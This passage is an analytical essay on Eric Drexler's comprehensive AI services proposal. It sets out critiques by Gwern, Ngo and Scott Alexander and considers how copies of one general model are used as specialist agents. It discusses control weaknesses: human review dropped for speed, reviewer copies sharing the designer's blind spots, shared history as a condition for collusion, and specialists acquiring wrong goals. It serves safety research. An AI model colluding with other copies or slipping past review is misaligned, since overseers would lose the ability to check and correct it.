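*Reframing Superintelligence* extends the modular idea from engineering to all work that AI might do. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services (CAIS). Each service performs a bounded task with bounded resources, and a comprehensive set includes services that develop new ones. The collection could then do anything a generally intelligent system could, without any single system having to be a general agent.

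The 2019 report keeps the engineering design almost unchanged, including its shared library, but relies much less on keeping systems ignorant. Drexler now treats tight limits on knowledge as one option among several. His main example is translation. A system translates novels and textbooks better if it knows about history, chemistry, sport and human motives, but its only task is still to translate.

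Drexler also doubts that strict divisions between subjects would be efficient. Google had trained one translation model with 278 million weights on 12 language pairs, and it came reasonably close to the best models for single pairs. Twelve separate models of that size would have had 3.3 billion weights in total. Drexler expects a module for translating chemistry textbooks to benefit from knowledge of mathematics, and one for the history of chemistry to benefit from knowledge of both chemistry and history. He concludes that the best divisions would be soft ones, chosen by developers for efficiency, that don't restrict any part's knowledge.

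He relies on optimisation for a particular task rather than on ignorance. If developers penalise a system for the computing power it uses, modelling or planning anything irrelevant to its task lowers its score, so training tends to remove that activity. He concludes that optimised components will have no spare computing time for planning world domination.

Drexler describes a translator as a function from one string of characters to another, but this also describes a chatbot that writes computer viruses on request. The translator's task is narrow because of its training. The efficiency argument assumes that developers train each system for one task, but language model companies train a single model for a great many tasks, so knowledge that is useless for translation is still worth keeping because it helps with other tasks.

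Drexler had doubted that this kind of training made sense. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he asked what single reward could teach a system organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots. Training a model to predict the next word in a large collection of text turned out to teach it a good deal of both chemistry and Greek, but not how to control such robots.

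He accepts that broad knowledge could be dangerous in some tasks. He writes that the risks could be enormous if an autonomous corporation used it to maximise profit without constraints. Safety then depends mainly on the task. If a translator with broad knowledge somehow acquired the wrong goal, it would lack the second safeguard that ignorance would have provided.

### Whether general agents would outcompete specialists

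Even if systems of specialists are safer, developers may not build them. Gwern (2016) argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems that only give people information will lose out to systems that act. One reason is that human review is slow. If a computer takes ten minutes to design a pump and an engineer takes 50 to review it, an infinitely fast computer would shorten the process only from 60 minutes to 50. Dropping the review would shorten it to ten, even without a faster computer.

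The human reviewer may also stop improving the results. In chess contests between teams that each combined people and computers, people once helped a great deal by choosing among the moves that programs suggested. Gwern writes that from about 2007, teams increasingly won because people on the opposing team made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Drexler accepts that speed will favour AI control in areas such as missile guidance and financial trading. He thinks strategic decisions are different, because people have time to consider them, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Tobias Baumann is fairly sceptical of this in his *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*. Ngo expects that a company will have no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice. Drexler's argument works better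 for engineering, because building a pump takes far longer than reviewing its design, and somebody has to find out what the customer wants anyway.

Gwern's other argument, that a system often learns faster when it can choose what to learn from, bears more directly on limiting knowledge. Suppose a seal fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,024 degrees. A learner that always tests the middle of the remaining range can find the limit to within one degree in ten tests, while one that receives results for evenly spaced temperatures needs about a thousand. Knowledge metering takes this choice away, so a metered specialist may need much more data to reach the same level.

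Developers can recover some of the advantage by letting the learner choose from a collection they have already audited, or choose experiments to run in a simulator, as the design generators do. Many of Gwern's other examples, such as a network that chooses which part of an image to examine closely, need no contact with the outside world. But if a field has no good simulator, a specialist has to experiment in the world or wait for someone else's results.

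Ngo objects to CAIS on the grounds that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He thinks many tasks don't divide neatly. For example, while writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how to split this work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays.

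Ngo accepts that the best systems may have modules, but doubts that people will be able to design or even understand those modules. Networks that learn their own internal divisions already tend to outperform those that follow divisions people have chosen. But Drexler's approach depends on each service having a known task. Without that requirement, Ngo points out, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways. Engineering suits the approach because engineers worked out how to divide their work long before AI, so success there would be weak evidence that the approach would work for tasks such as running a company.

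The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander was more sympathetic in *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), but raised three doubts. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to need common sense drawn from many fields. Drexler answers that a system with such broad understanding can still be a service. Alexander also wondered whether training in simulated worlds might produce agents more easily than services, and whether a system can think well without deciding for itself what to look into next.

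He didn't understand why Drexler expected so little pressure to build agents if they would be more effective, and he reached no firm conclusion. Drexler does expect somebody to build a dangerous agent eventually, but hopes that people will by then have superhuman services to help detect and contain it. That depends on the services arriving first.

### General models in specialist roles

Developers in 2025 and 2026 commonly make specialists by giving copies of one general model different instructions, tools and documents. One copy might plan a program, another write it and a third review it. This limits each copy's context but doesn't change its weights. The copy that writes the code need not be told who the customer is, but a copy told to design pumps still contains what the model learned about politics and psychology. A reviewer with the same weights as the designer is also likely to miss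 the same mistakes. The copies also share a history, which Drexler lists among the conditions for collusion.

Many of these copies are also agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are making their models more agentic because customers want it. This is the commercial pressure that Gwern predicted.

The cost of training helps to explain why general models have done so well. If a specialist costs s to train from scratch, a general model costs F, and adapting the general model to a task costs a, the general model is the cheaper way to cover n tasks when

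F + na < ns, or n > F ÷ (s − a).

If F were £1 billion, s £10 million and a £1 million, the general model would be cheaper for 112 or more tasks. People already use general models for far more tasks than that. A world of separately trained services was easier to imagine in 2019, when general models were less capable and adapting them was a new technique.

A specialist can be cheaper to run, because a smaller network needs less computation for each answer. If it saves 0.1 pence per request, it recovers the extra £9 million in training costs after nine billion requests. A popular translation service might handle that many, but a system for designing pumps wouldn't. Even at that volume, a company could save money by training a small model to imitate the large one, though the small model might pick up unintended traits along with the skill.

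The comparison also assumes that a specialist trained from scratch performs as well as an adapted general model. Narrow training was enough for AlphaZero in chess, but not for the language models in the work IAIFI describes. Drexler's distilled learner might overcome this problem, but nobody has built it.

Removable modules, like those that Roland and colleagues tested, are a cheaper way to give a model real gaps in its knowledge. A developer could remove the virology and cybersecurity modules from such a model and then use it to design pumps. The model would still know far more about the world than Drexler's specialists were meant to, but it could read the manager's request without a separate component to translate it.
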